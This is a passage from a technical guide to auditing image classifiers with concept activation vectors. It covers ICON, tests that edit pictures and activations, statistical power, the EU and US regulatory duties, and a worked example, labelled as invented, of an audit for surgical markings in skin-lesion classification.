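The study also found that the difference of means produces more similar CAVs for different objects than a classifier does. Their average cosine was 0.21 with the difference of means and 0.09 with a classifier, and the similarity under the difference of means grew as the researchers added examples. The difference of means may still be the best choice for a small set, but an auditor who uses it has more reason to check for entanglement.

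Flawed CAVs can still give sensible scores. ResNet-50 distinguishes 117 breeds of dog, so a CAV for "dog" should raise the outputs for those breeds more than for other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this for all 1,000 classes, using pictures of dogs. The average TCAV score was about 0.7 for the breeds and near 0.5 for most other classes, whichever method they used to fit the CAV. Some related classes, such as monkeys and apes, also scored higher. The dog breeds did not stand out at several late layers, even though classifiers trained on later layers are usually more accurate.

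An auditor can use such a test as a positive control. Before testing for rulers, she checks that a concept known to matter to the class gets a high score when fitted with the same number of examples at the same layer. If it doesn't, a neutral score for rulers is little evidence that the network doesn't use them. The dog test covers one network and one concept, so we can't infer much from it about how often TCAV passes.

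### Separating correlated concepts with ICON

A CAV is fitted to one concept at a time, so it cannot separate a concept from its correlates unless they occur separately in the examples. In an August 2026 preprint, Rane and colleagues analyse all the concepts together using a method called ICON, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. ICON needs a set of pictures that are each labelled for every concept.

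1. Partial least squares, a statistical method for two large sets of correlated variables, finds the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of labels with the largest covariance. It subtracts what they explain and looks for the next pair, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
2. Within each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. It enters them into a regression in that order and credits each with only the variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
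3. It adds up each concept's credit over all pairs and divides by the layer's total variance.

Suppose a layer has a single number that depends only on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income alone would explain 0.6² = 36% of the number's variance. ICON enters sex first, and because sex explains all of the variance, ICON attributes 0% to income.

The researchers tested ICON on 90 small networks and artificial pictures for which they knew each concept's true share. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at the two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the logit, another method was slightly better (0.14 against 0.15). As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts grew to 8 to 12 times its original level, while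 the importance ICON gave them rose by at most a fifth.

In the skin-cancer audit, ICON gave the microscope artifact less than 1% at the last two layers of the network that had never seen it, however strongly the artifact was correlated with melanoma in the audit pictures. The researchers then tested a network that had learned to use the artifact, and added a timestamp, which this network had never seen, to some of the microscope pictures. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1%, while the TCAV-based scores gave it about 9% with the difference of means and between 0.5% and 11% with an ordinary classifier.

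These tests with strong correlations measure how well ICON avoids false alarms, but not how often it misses a real shortcut. It can miss a weaker variable because it attributes shared variance to the strongest one. Suppose a layer's number is 0.8 × diagnosis + 0.2 × ruler, where both variables are standardized and have a correlation of 0.9 in the audit pictures. ICON would attribute 99.2% of the variance to the diagnosis and 0.8% to the ruler, although the ruler has a quarter of the diagnosis's weight. Auditing with pictures in which rulers are about equally common in every diagnosis fixes this.

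ICON also needs more labels than most small audits have. In simulations, its error levelled off at about 250 pictures. Like a CAV, it assumes that concepts are linear directions, and it only observes the network's activations without changing anything. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

### Why a slope is weaker evidence than a change

The sensitivity score is also only a slope at one point, and slopes can change quickly. In the worked case with three zebras, the average striped picture lies 5.47 further along the CAV than the average reference picture. The table compares the change in the zebra logit that the slope predicts for a step of this length with the actual change.

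| Zebra picture | Sensitivity score | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| C | −0.8 | −4.4 | −0.8 |

For picture C, the slope predicts a large fall, but the logit barely changes, and a step longer than 6.7 would raise it. The TCAV score counts C as negative because it uses only the sign of the slope at the starting point. The error can also go the other way, when a network's output changes steeply over a tiny step and then levels off.

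A slope also doesn't show whether any real picture could produce the changed activation. Adding a ruler to a photograph changes many features at once, depending on how the network encodes rulers, and these changes may have little to do with the CAV. Actually changing the picture or the activation tests part of the claim directly.

### Editing the concept in the picture

The most direct test is to add or remove the concept and compare the outputs. For rulers, the auditor makes two copies of each picture. She pastes a ruler into one and a plain strip of the same size into the same place in the other, then subtracts the melanoma logit for the strip copy from the logit for the ruler copy. The strip controls for the network's reaction to any pasted object. She should use lesions with different diagnoses and vary the ruler's position.

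This test compares each picture with itself, so it needs few pictures. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, 40 pictures give a standard error of 0.13, and the test would detect an average shift of 0.35 logits 80% of the time. The earlier test of the average logit shift, with 20 ruler pictures and 200 references, could detect only shifts of 1.3 logits or more.

The auditor can use the same pairs to check whether the CAV means "ruler". In each pair, the auditor subtracts the activation of the strip picture from that of the ruler picture, then averages the differences across all pairs. This average estimates the direction in which rulers move the activation. Its cosine with the ruler CAV should be clearly higher than its cosine with CAVs of unrelated concepts.

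The edits must be believable. A pasted ruler without a shadow may affect the network differently from a real one, and removing a ruler requires inventing the skin beneath it. Photographing the same lesion with and without the ruler avoids both problems. Irregular blood vessels can't simply be removed for a second photograph, so the auditor may need a specialist to judge whether edited pictures look real.

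Hiding parts of a picture is cruder but works for more concepts. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues use it in the preprint *ConceptSMILE* (2026) to audit concept explanations of retinal photographs. They test MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model that answers questions about the picture. Both systems report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They divide each picture into small regions, hide different combinations of them, and record how each concept's reported strength changes. They then fit a simpler model that predicts these changes from which regions are hidden, giving more weight to pictures that stay close to the original.

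For a reliable concept, hiding more of the relevant regions should change the response more. Adding a date or a logo to the picture should not change the explanation. Mollapour and colleagues measure this stability by comparing the explanations before and after the addition. They divide the number of important regions the two explanations share by the number that appear in either. If each has five important regions and they share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

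Reliability differed between the concepts and between the two systems. MedSAM located the concepts better than the vision-language model did, and the simpler model reproduced MedSAM's responses most closely, explaining 85% of their variation. The vision-language model's responses to blood vessels followed the hidden evidence more closely, and its explanations were more stable under some of the added marks. A single reliability figure for a whole system would not show these differences.

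The 85% measures how predictable MedSAM's responses are, not how often they are correct. The study audits the reported concepts, not CAVs or the influence of a concept on a diagnosis. An auditor could apply the procedure to a CAV by hiding the ruler and checking whether the activation moves back along the "ruler" direction. Hidden regions look unnatural, so she should also hide regions of the same size elsewhere in the picture for comparison.

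### Moving or removing the direction

Instead of editing the picture, the auditor can change the activation and let the rest of the network compute a new output. To remove a CAV v of length 1 from an activation a, she computes

a′ = a − ((a − m) · v) v

where m is the average activation of the references. Every picture then has the same value along the CAV as the average reference, and everything perpendicular to the CAV stays the same. To add the concept, she moves the activation along v by a chosen distance. That distance should stay within the range of real pictures. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, typically used steps of 1% of the average activation's length.

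Any large enough change to an activation can alter the output, so the auditor should compare the effect of removing the CAV with the effect of moving each activation the same distance along random directions. Removing a random direction would be too small a change for a fair comparison. In a layer with d = 2,048, a random direction contains on average only 1/2,048 of the variance of the activations, so removing it changes almost nothing, and nearly any CAV would look important beside it.

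CAVs fitted to random sets of pictures are a stricter comparison, because they tend to lie along directions in which real pictures vary. Nicolson and colleagues used both kinds of comparison in their layer experiments, but measured the effect on later activations rather than on the network's answers. Suppose removing the "ruler" CAV changes the network's answer for 6% of the melanoma pictures, and removing a random CAV changes at least as many answers for 40 of 999 random CAVs. The p-value is then (40 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 4.1%.

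This test shows that the network uses the direction, but not that the direction means "ruler", since an entangled CAV can easily pass. The auditor therefore needs to read this result together with the one from the edited pictures.

| Adding a ruler to the picture | Moving along the "ruler" CAV | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes it more than random CAVs do | The network reacts to rulers, and the CAV captures at least part of this |
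| No clear change | Changes it more than random CAVs do | The CAV contains something else that the network uses |
| Changes the output | No more than random CAVs | The network reacts to rulers, but the CAV or the layer misses it |
| No clear change | No more than random CAVs | Any effect is too small for these tests to detect |

### Comparing error rates with and without the concept

The third check compares the network's error rates on pictures with and without the concept, so it needs no access to the network's activations. For example, the network might wrongly flag as melanoma 20 of 100 harmless lesions photographed with a ruler and 10 of 100 photographed without one. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 20, so even 200 labelled pictures are barely enough to establish that there is a difference.

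Doctors may also put rulers next to lesions that look suspicious, and the network would then make more errors on those pictures even if it ignored the rulers. Matching the two groups by diagnosis, hospital and lesion size reduces this problem but can't remove it. Rane and colleagues avoided it by inserting the microscope artifact themselves. They trained nine networks on data with the artifact in 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, then measured how much each network's accuracy dropped when they removed the artifact from the test pictures. The drop grew steadily from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

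When nobody can edit the concept, as with a patient's income, the auditor can resample the data. Rane and colleagues did this to test a network that estimates age from brain scans. They drew two groups of people with the same age distribution. In one group, the concept kept its natural correlation with age. In the other, they balanced the concept within every two-year age band, which nearly removed the correlation. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group.

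They tested six concepts, and the average error never changed by more than 0.07 years, compared with an overall error of 2.9 years. A linear probe had ranked sex second among the concepts other than age, yet balancing it changed the error by only 0.002 years. They could not test employment status, which the probe ranked first, in this way because some age groups contained, for example, no retired people.

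Retraining gives less direct evidence. The same researchers trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which removed about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. This supports ICON's result, but the evidence is about what networks learn from such data, so an auditor judging one finished model still needs to test that model.

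### How far TCAV agrees with these checks

In Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer networks, the loss of accuracy without the artifact shows how much each network relied on it, so concept scores can be compared directly with that reliance. ICON tracked it closely, attributing about 0% of the logit to the artifact in the clean network and 43% in the network trained with the artifact in 90% of melanomas. The TCAV-based scores were high even for the clean network, which had never seen the artifact, and differed only slightly and inconsistently between that network and one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas.

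This counts against TCAV as a detector of shortcuts, with some reservations. The second network lost only about 1.3 points of accuracy without the artifact, so there was little reliance on it to detect. The researchers also converted the TCAV scores into distances from 0.5 and divided them by the total over all concepts and diagnoses, so a change in one concept's score could change another concept's figure. The main comparisons used the last two layers, which are followed by few or no non-linear operations and where scores tend towards 0 or 1 whatever the concept. TCAV might do better at an earlier layer.

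TCAV did better in Kim and colleagues' older experiment with captions, where its scores tracked how much accuracy the networks lost without the captions. Rane and colleagues kept the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the audit pictures at a modest 0.30 when they compared networks, so that correlation is unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor can't know how closely her TCAV score matches the result of an intervention in her network until she has done one, so even a small test with edited pictures is better evidence than another 500 runs of TCAV.

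### When a mixed direction is the right answer

An entangled CAV may describe the network correctly. In the third version of Elements, red and triangle always occur together, so the network need not represent them separately, and a "pure" red direction might correspond to nothing it has learned. Nicolson and colleagues make a similar point about blue and the sky, which are associated in the real world. They suggest using entangled CAVs to discover such associations rather than giving up the method.

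This defence works only if the mixing comes from the network and not from the examples. To find out, the auditor refits the CAV with counterexamples, such as red squares in the concept set and blue triangles among the references. If the CAV no longer responds to triangles, the examples caused the mixing. If it still does, the network probably links the two concepts, at least along any direction she can find with so few pictures.

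If rulers and melanoma remain entangled even with balanced examples, the network may have learned to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma, which is the shortcut the auditor is looking for. But the CAV alone can't show whether the network reacts to the ruler, the lesion or only the two together. To find out, the auditor needs pictures of harmless lesions with a ruler and of melanomas without one.

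## What regulators ask for and what an audit finding can claim

After running these checks, the auditor has to write a finding that others, such as a hospital, a certifying body or a court, may act on. The EU AI Act, EU data protection law and the US rules on bank models, credit refusals and medical devices do not prescribe an explanation method, and none of them mentions TCAV or any other concept-based method. Schnoor and colleagues observe that practitioners increasingly report TCAV scores in regulated settings, and warn that a score that changes between reruns can reverse a conclusion without anyone noticing.

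The rules differ mainly in what must be explained. Some require a description of the model, including its purpose, its accuracy and the conditions under which it fails. Others entitle a person to know why a decision went against them. A TCAV score covers a whole class of inputs, so it can contribute to a description of the model but can't explain a decision about one person.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

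The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing whether someone should get credit. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that needs an independent safety assessment. A skin-lesion classifier would normally belong to this second group, as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system, also has duties.

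Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that lets authorities and independent assessors judge whether the system complies. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this documentation must at least state the system's purpose and version. Annex IV, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lists the system's general logic, the main design choices and their assumptions, and the relevance of the different parameters. It also requires signed and dated test reports, and a concept audit fits best among these reports. A concept audit would describe the general logic poorly, because ten concept scores cover only the ten ideas the auditor thought of.

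The official text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the expected level of accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require every provider to build in an explanation tool.

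A confirmed shortcut still belongs in these instructions. If a classifier raises more false alarms when a surgeon has drawn on the skin, the hospital needs to know, whether the auditor found the problem with TCAV or by comparing photographs.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of this bias, and that authorities will struggle to enforce a duty to make people aware of it.

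Showing the overseer an explanation doesn't necessarily help. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) studied sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy with a model that explained its estimates by comparison with typical images. Explanations that didn't match how the sonographers made decisions could reduce both their trust and their performance. The model didn't use concept activation vectors, but the result is a good reason to test whether a concept score helps the people who will see it before calling it an oversight measure. Nicolson also argues that researchers should judge an explanation by how useful it is for a stated purpose and type of user.

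Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy and how it was measured. A TCAV score doesn't measure accuracy, because a network can respond strongly to a concept and still classify the image correctly. The difference in the network's accuracy between lesions with and without surgical markings is much closer to what the article requires.

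### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all four of these articles. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For high-risk products, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

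The duties for medical devices may also become narrower before they apply. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 11 and 13 to 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier in 2029 that is exempt from these duties, though medical device law would still apply. An auditor should record when the audited type first went on sale, because the applicable rules may depend on that date.

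### Explaining one person's decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the uses in Annex III other than critical infrastructure, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If software is high-risk only as a medical device, a patient whose skin lesion it assessed can't rely on this right.

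Article 86 has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear what anyone can demand under the article before December 2027. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively.

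EU data protection law already gives people a similar right. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a solely automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's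 interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

In the United States, Regulation B entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

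A TCAV score does not give these people what they are entitled to. Suppose a bank's network has a score of 0.71 for the concept "unstable income" and the class "refuse". For 29% of the refused applicants, a small step towards unstable income would lower the refusal output or leave it unchanged, so it would be wrong to give them "unstable income" as the reason. The reason may also fail Regulation B's test, because "unstable income" is a direction the auditor fitted and may not correspond to any factor the lender considered.

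An applicant's own sensitivity score is more relevant, but it gives only the slope at one point. The bank can answer the question the court described by entering the same application with a higher income and seeing whether the decision changes. This test requires no concept direction and no access to the network's activations.

### US guidance on bank models and medical devices

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance for banks in the United States. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

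Of the official texts discussed here, this guidance comes closest to recommending the kind of work an auditor does with TCAV. It advises banks to check whether a model's design is sound, and mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as practical ways to do this for some models. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to bring about changes. A concept audit could serve as an interpretability measure, but the guidance doesn't specify what would make one adequate.

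The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but not generative or agentic AI. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including these two types. The agencies also withdrew older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Many banks buy their models, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not share the code, data or methodology. Computing a TCAV score requires access to the model's activations and gradients. Without that access, a bank can still change the inputs and compare the outputs. It can also negotiate access before it signs the contract.

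The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance with its uncertainty and for relevant patient groups, and explain the device's limitations to users. The guidance wouldn't bind manufacturers even in its final version. Manufacturers should check whether the FDA has replaced the draft before citing it. An auditor who finds that a classifier performs worse on marked lesions can report this as a performance finding, with a TCAV score as supporting material at most.

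### Six claims and the evidence for each

An auditor can make six claims from a concept audit, whatever the legal setting. The table lists them from least to most demanding, using the example of a classifier that may respond to surgical markings, the pen lines surgeons draw on the skin around a lesion.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The layer distinguishes the marked pictures from the references | Accuracy on held-out pictures, clearly above the accuracy with shuffled labels | The sets may differ in camera or lighting as well |
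| The direction survives new examples | Similar directions when both sets are new, with several independent sources | Every source may share the same accidental feature |
| The melanoma output rises along the direction | A score further from neutral than those of random concept sets, with an interval over full redraws | The direction may stand for something else |
| The direction means "surgical marking" | Results that hold with counterexamples and matched references, and agreement with the change that real markings cause | The network may not use the direction |
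| The classifier relies on markings in use | A change in output when someone adds or removes markings in pictures like those the clinic takes | Other clinics may use other pens or mark other lesions |
| The classifier does not use markings | Effects too small to matter for every relevant type of marking, lesion and clinic | Nobody can test every type |

An auditor doesn't have to establish the claims in order. She can show that the classifier relies on markings before she fits any direction, by photographing the same lesions with and without markings and comparing the outputs. A direction can also be stable, correctly named and clearly linked to the output even though markings make no practical difference to that output, because the slope doesn't measure how far a real marking moves the activation.

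Whether the classifier relies on markings "in use" also depends on how often they occur. Suppose markings raise the false alarm rate for harmless lesions from 10% to 25%. This adds 0.75 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate in a clinic that marks 5% of its harmless lesions before photographing them, and 9 points in a surgical department that marks 60%. The network is the same in both places, so auditors who report a finding about use have to specify where and how people use it.

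The wording of a finding should match what the auditor measured. Most readers will understand "the classifier uses surgical markings" as a claim about its decisions. An auditor who has only a score should write that the melanoma output rose along a direction fitted to pictures with surgical markings, even though this is clumsier.

### Why a low score cannot show that a concept is unused

A TCAV score near 0 usually means that the concept has a consistently negative influence, and a score near 0.5 can hide strong effects that cancel out. A low score is therefore not enough to conclude that the network ignores the concept.

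A network may depend heavily on a concept even if every sensitivity score is exactly zero. Suppose a network measures the amount of marking in a picture as a number m and adds 2 × m to the melanoma logit, but treats any m below 0 as 0 and any m above 1 as 1. Pictures without markings have m = −0.5 and pictures with markings have m = 1.5. A small change in m doesn't affect the logit in either group, so every sensitivity score is zero. The TCAV score is also 0, because TCAV counts zeros with the negative scores. Yet adding a marking raises the logit by 2, which multiplies the odds of a melanoma diagnosis by 7.4. Real networks are seldom this flat, but many contain functions that level off.

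An auditor may also compute the score from the wrong pictures. The TCAV score for melanoma is normally computed from pictures of melanomas. The most visible harm from a shortcut based on markings would be false alarms on harmless lesions, which the score normally excludes. The network may treat the two groups differently. For example, markings may not affect its output when the lesion already looks malignant.

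The fitted direction can also miss the part of the concept that the network uses. If the examples mostly show purple circles and the network responds to short black lines, a neutral score for that direction provides little information about the lines. With only a few dozen examples, the test may also be unable to reliably detect an effect large enough to matter.

An auditor can support the narrower claim that the effect is too small to matter under stated conditions. Suppose the limit is again 0.2 logits, and the differences in the model's output between photographs of the same lesion with and without markings have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. If the true average effect is zero, she needs about 168 pairs for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls within 0.2 logits of zero. She must also check that large effects in opposite directions aren't canceling out in the average. The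 finding covers the pens, lesions and clinics in the sample.

Only the design of the software can justify a stronger claim. If the software crops every picture so that no marking reaches the network, the network can't use markings. The auditor then has to check the cropping, which is much easier than interpreting the network.

### An invented audit of surgical markings

Suppose a provider wants to sell a skin-lesion classifier and asks an auditor whether surgical markings raise its melanoma output. Surgeons tend to mark lesions they intend to remove, so markings could easily have accompanied melanoma in the training pictures. The auditor finds 25 pictures with markings, 14 from one hospital, 8 from another and 3 from a third. She takes 500 random pictures as references and fits a difference of means at a layer she chose in advance. Of 200 melanoma pictures, 142 have a positive sensitivity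 score, so the TCAV score is 0.71.

She then resamples the hospitals, their pictures, the references and the melanoma pictures to estimate how much the score would vary if she drew all of them again. The middle 95% of the resampled scores range from 0.48 to 0.88.

Redrawing only the references would have made the result look far more certain. If 50 such runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% interval for their average would be about 0.70 to 0.72, and the original t-test would give a t of about 30. The interval over full redraws is about 14 times as wide, and adding references would hardly narrow it because twenty per marked picture are already enough.

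The main weakness is the small number of hospitals. Suppose, as before, that 30% of the variance in the concept activations is between hospitals and 70% is between pictures within a hospital. Because 14 of the 25 pictures come from a single hospital, the set gives about as much information as six independent pictures. Under the earlier assumptions about the size of the noise, two audits, each using different marked pictures from three other hospitals, would produce directions with a cosine of only about 0.39. If the audits used the same marked pictures and new references, the cosine would be 0.99.

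The interval is also uncertain. A bootstrap of three hospitals has only ten possible combinations, and one sample in nine consists of the same hospital drawn three times. With three hospitals of similar size, the bootstrap would understate the variance between them by a third, and the unequal sizes here make it even less reliable. If most of the variation came from differences between hospitals, correcting this understatement would widen the interval to roughly 0.43 to 0.92.

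It therefore matters little that 0.5 falls just inside the interval. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.10, which puts the score about 2.1 standard errors above 0.5. That calculation would make the result significant, even though the interval includes 0.5. Three hospitals are too few to settle the question, and the finding shouldn't depend on which calculation the auditor prefers.

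The evidence supports this finding:

> In version 2.1 of the classifier, a small step along a direction fitted to 25 pictures with surgical markings raised the melanoma output for 142 of 200 melanoma pictures (score 0.71). When we resampled the hospitals and all the pictures, 95% of the scores fell between 0.48 and 0.88, so another set of marked pictures could give a neutral score. Three hospitals are too few to estimate this variation well. We have not tested whether the direction represents surgical markings or whether markings change the classifier's answers, but the result justifies direct tests.

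It does not support this one:

> The classifier relies on surgical markings to diagnose melanoma.

The auditor hasn't shown that the direction means "surgical marking". Surgeons tend to mark suspicious lesions, so with random references the direction may point partly towards melanoma. She also hasn't altered any picture to see whether the classifier's output changes. Some readers may take 0.71 to mean that markings account for 71% of the diagnosis, but the score doesn't measure the size of the effect.

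Nor does the evidence support the opposite finding:

> Surgical markings have no significant effect, so the classifier does not use them.

The interval includes both 0.5 and 0.88. If the products of gradient and activation have a standard deviation of 2 logits, as in the earlier calculation, a set equivalent to about six independent pictures would reliably reveal only an average shift of at least about 2.2 logits, which multiplies the odds of a melanoma diagnosis by nine. The audit could easily have missed an effect that doubled or tripled the odds.

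### The next test

The auditor should next photograph the same lesions with and without markings. She recruits 60 patients with harmless lesions, ten from each of six hospitals that contributed none of the 25 marked pictures. A nurse photographs each lesion twice, draws a typical surgical marking around it, and photographs it again with the same camera and lighting. The two unmarked photographs show how much the network's output varies when nothing relevant has changed. Before she sees any results, the auditor decides to compare each marked photograph with the first unmarked one.

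She measures the change in the melanoma logit and counts how many lesions the classifier flags. The count matters more to a hospital, because each additional false alarm may mean an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose the classifier flags 6 of the 60 harmless lesions without markings and 15 of the same 60 with them, because ten lesions became false alarms and one was no longer flagged. If markings made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to one would be 1.2%.

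This result would support a much stronger finding, that surgical markings raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 15 among 60 harmless lesions from six hospitals. The provider could report this finding in the instructions for use, or crop the pictures and repeat the test. If the results came mostly from one hospital, the finding would need to be more cautious, because the calculation treats the lesions as independent. Because the test covers only harmless lesions, a separate set of photographs would be needed to find out whether markings help or hinder the detection of melanomas.

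If the number of false alarms hardly changed, the TCAV score would still need an explanation. The direction might reflect melanoma or a feature of the three original hospitals, or markings might matter only when the lesion already looks suspicious. The auditor should report both the TCAV score and the false-alarm result, because a provider who published only the reassuring false-alarm result would hide a reason to test further.

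### What the report must disclose

No regulator prescribes a disclosure list for concept audits. The list below covers what another auditor would need to repeat the analysis and what a reader would need to avoid overestimating it. People who didn't commission the report may also read it. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, in accessible language, when they need it for their work. The report should therefore open with a one-page summary in plain language. The right-hand column continues the invented audit, at the stage before the photographic test.

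| Disclose | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended readers | Test report for the technical documentation; not an explanation of any patient's diagnosis |
| Model and access | Version 2.1, not yet on sale; full access to activations and gradients, none to the training pictures |
| Independence | The provider paid; the auditor chose the pictures and fixed the analysis before computing any score |
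| Examples | Full data sheet in an appendix; 25 marked pictures (14, 8 and 3 from three hospitals), 500 random references |
| Direction | Difference of means at one layer; 76% accuracy on held-out pictures, 50% on average with shuffled labels |
| Stability | Cosine of 0.99 with new references only, about 0.39 with both sets new |
| Score | 142 of 200 positive (0.71); 60 clearly positive, 12 clearly negative, 128 borderline |
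| Interval | 0.48 to 0.88 over resampled hospitals, pictures and references; probably too narrow |
| All tests, including unwelcome ones | Three layers, with scores of 0.71 (main layer), 0.66 and 0.52 |
| Smallest reliably detectable effect | An average shift of about 2.2 logits |
| Positive control | A known sign of melanoma, also fitted with 25 pictures, scored 0.84 at the main layer |
| Meaning of the direction | Not yet tested; markings and melanoma probably occur together in the examples |
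| Effect of changing the picture | Not yet tested; 60 lesions at six hospitals planned |
| Claims the evidence does not support | That the classifier relies on markings; that it does not use them |
| Events that require a new audit | Retraining, a different decision threshold, a new camera, or use in a new type of clinic |
| Material for repeating the analysis | Code, random seeds and picture identifiers; the pictures themselves on request, subject to patient consent |
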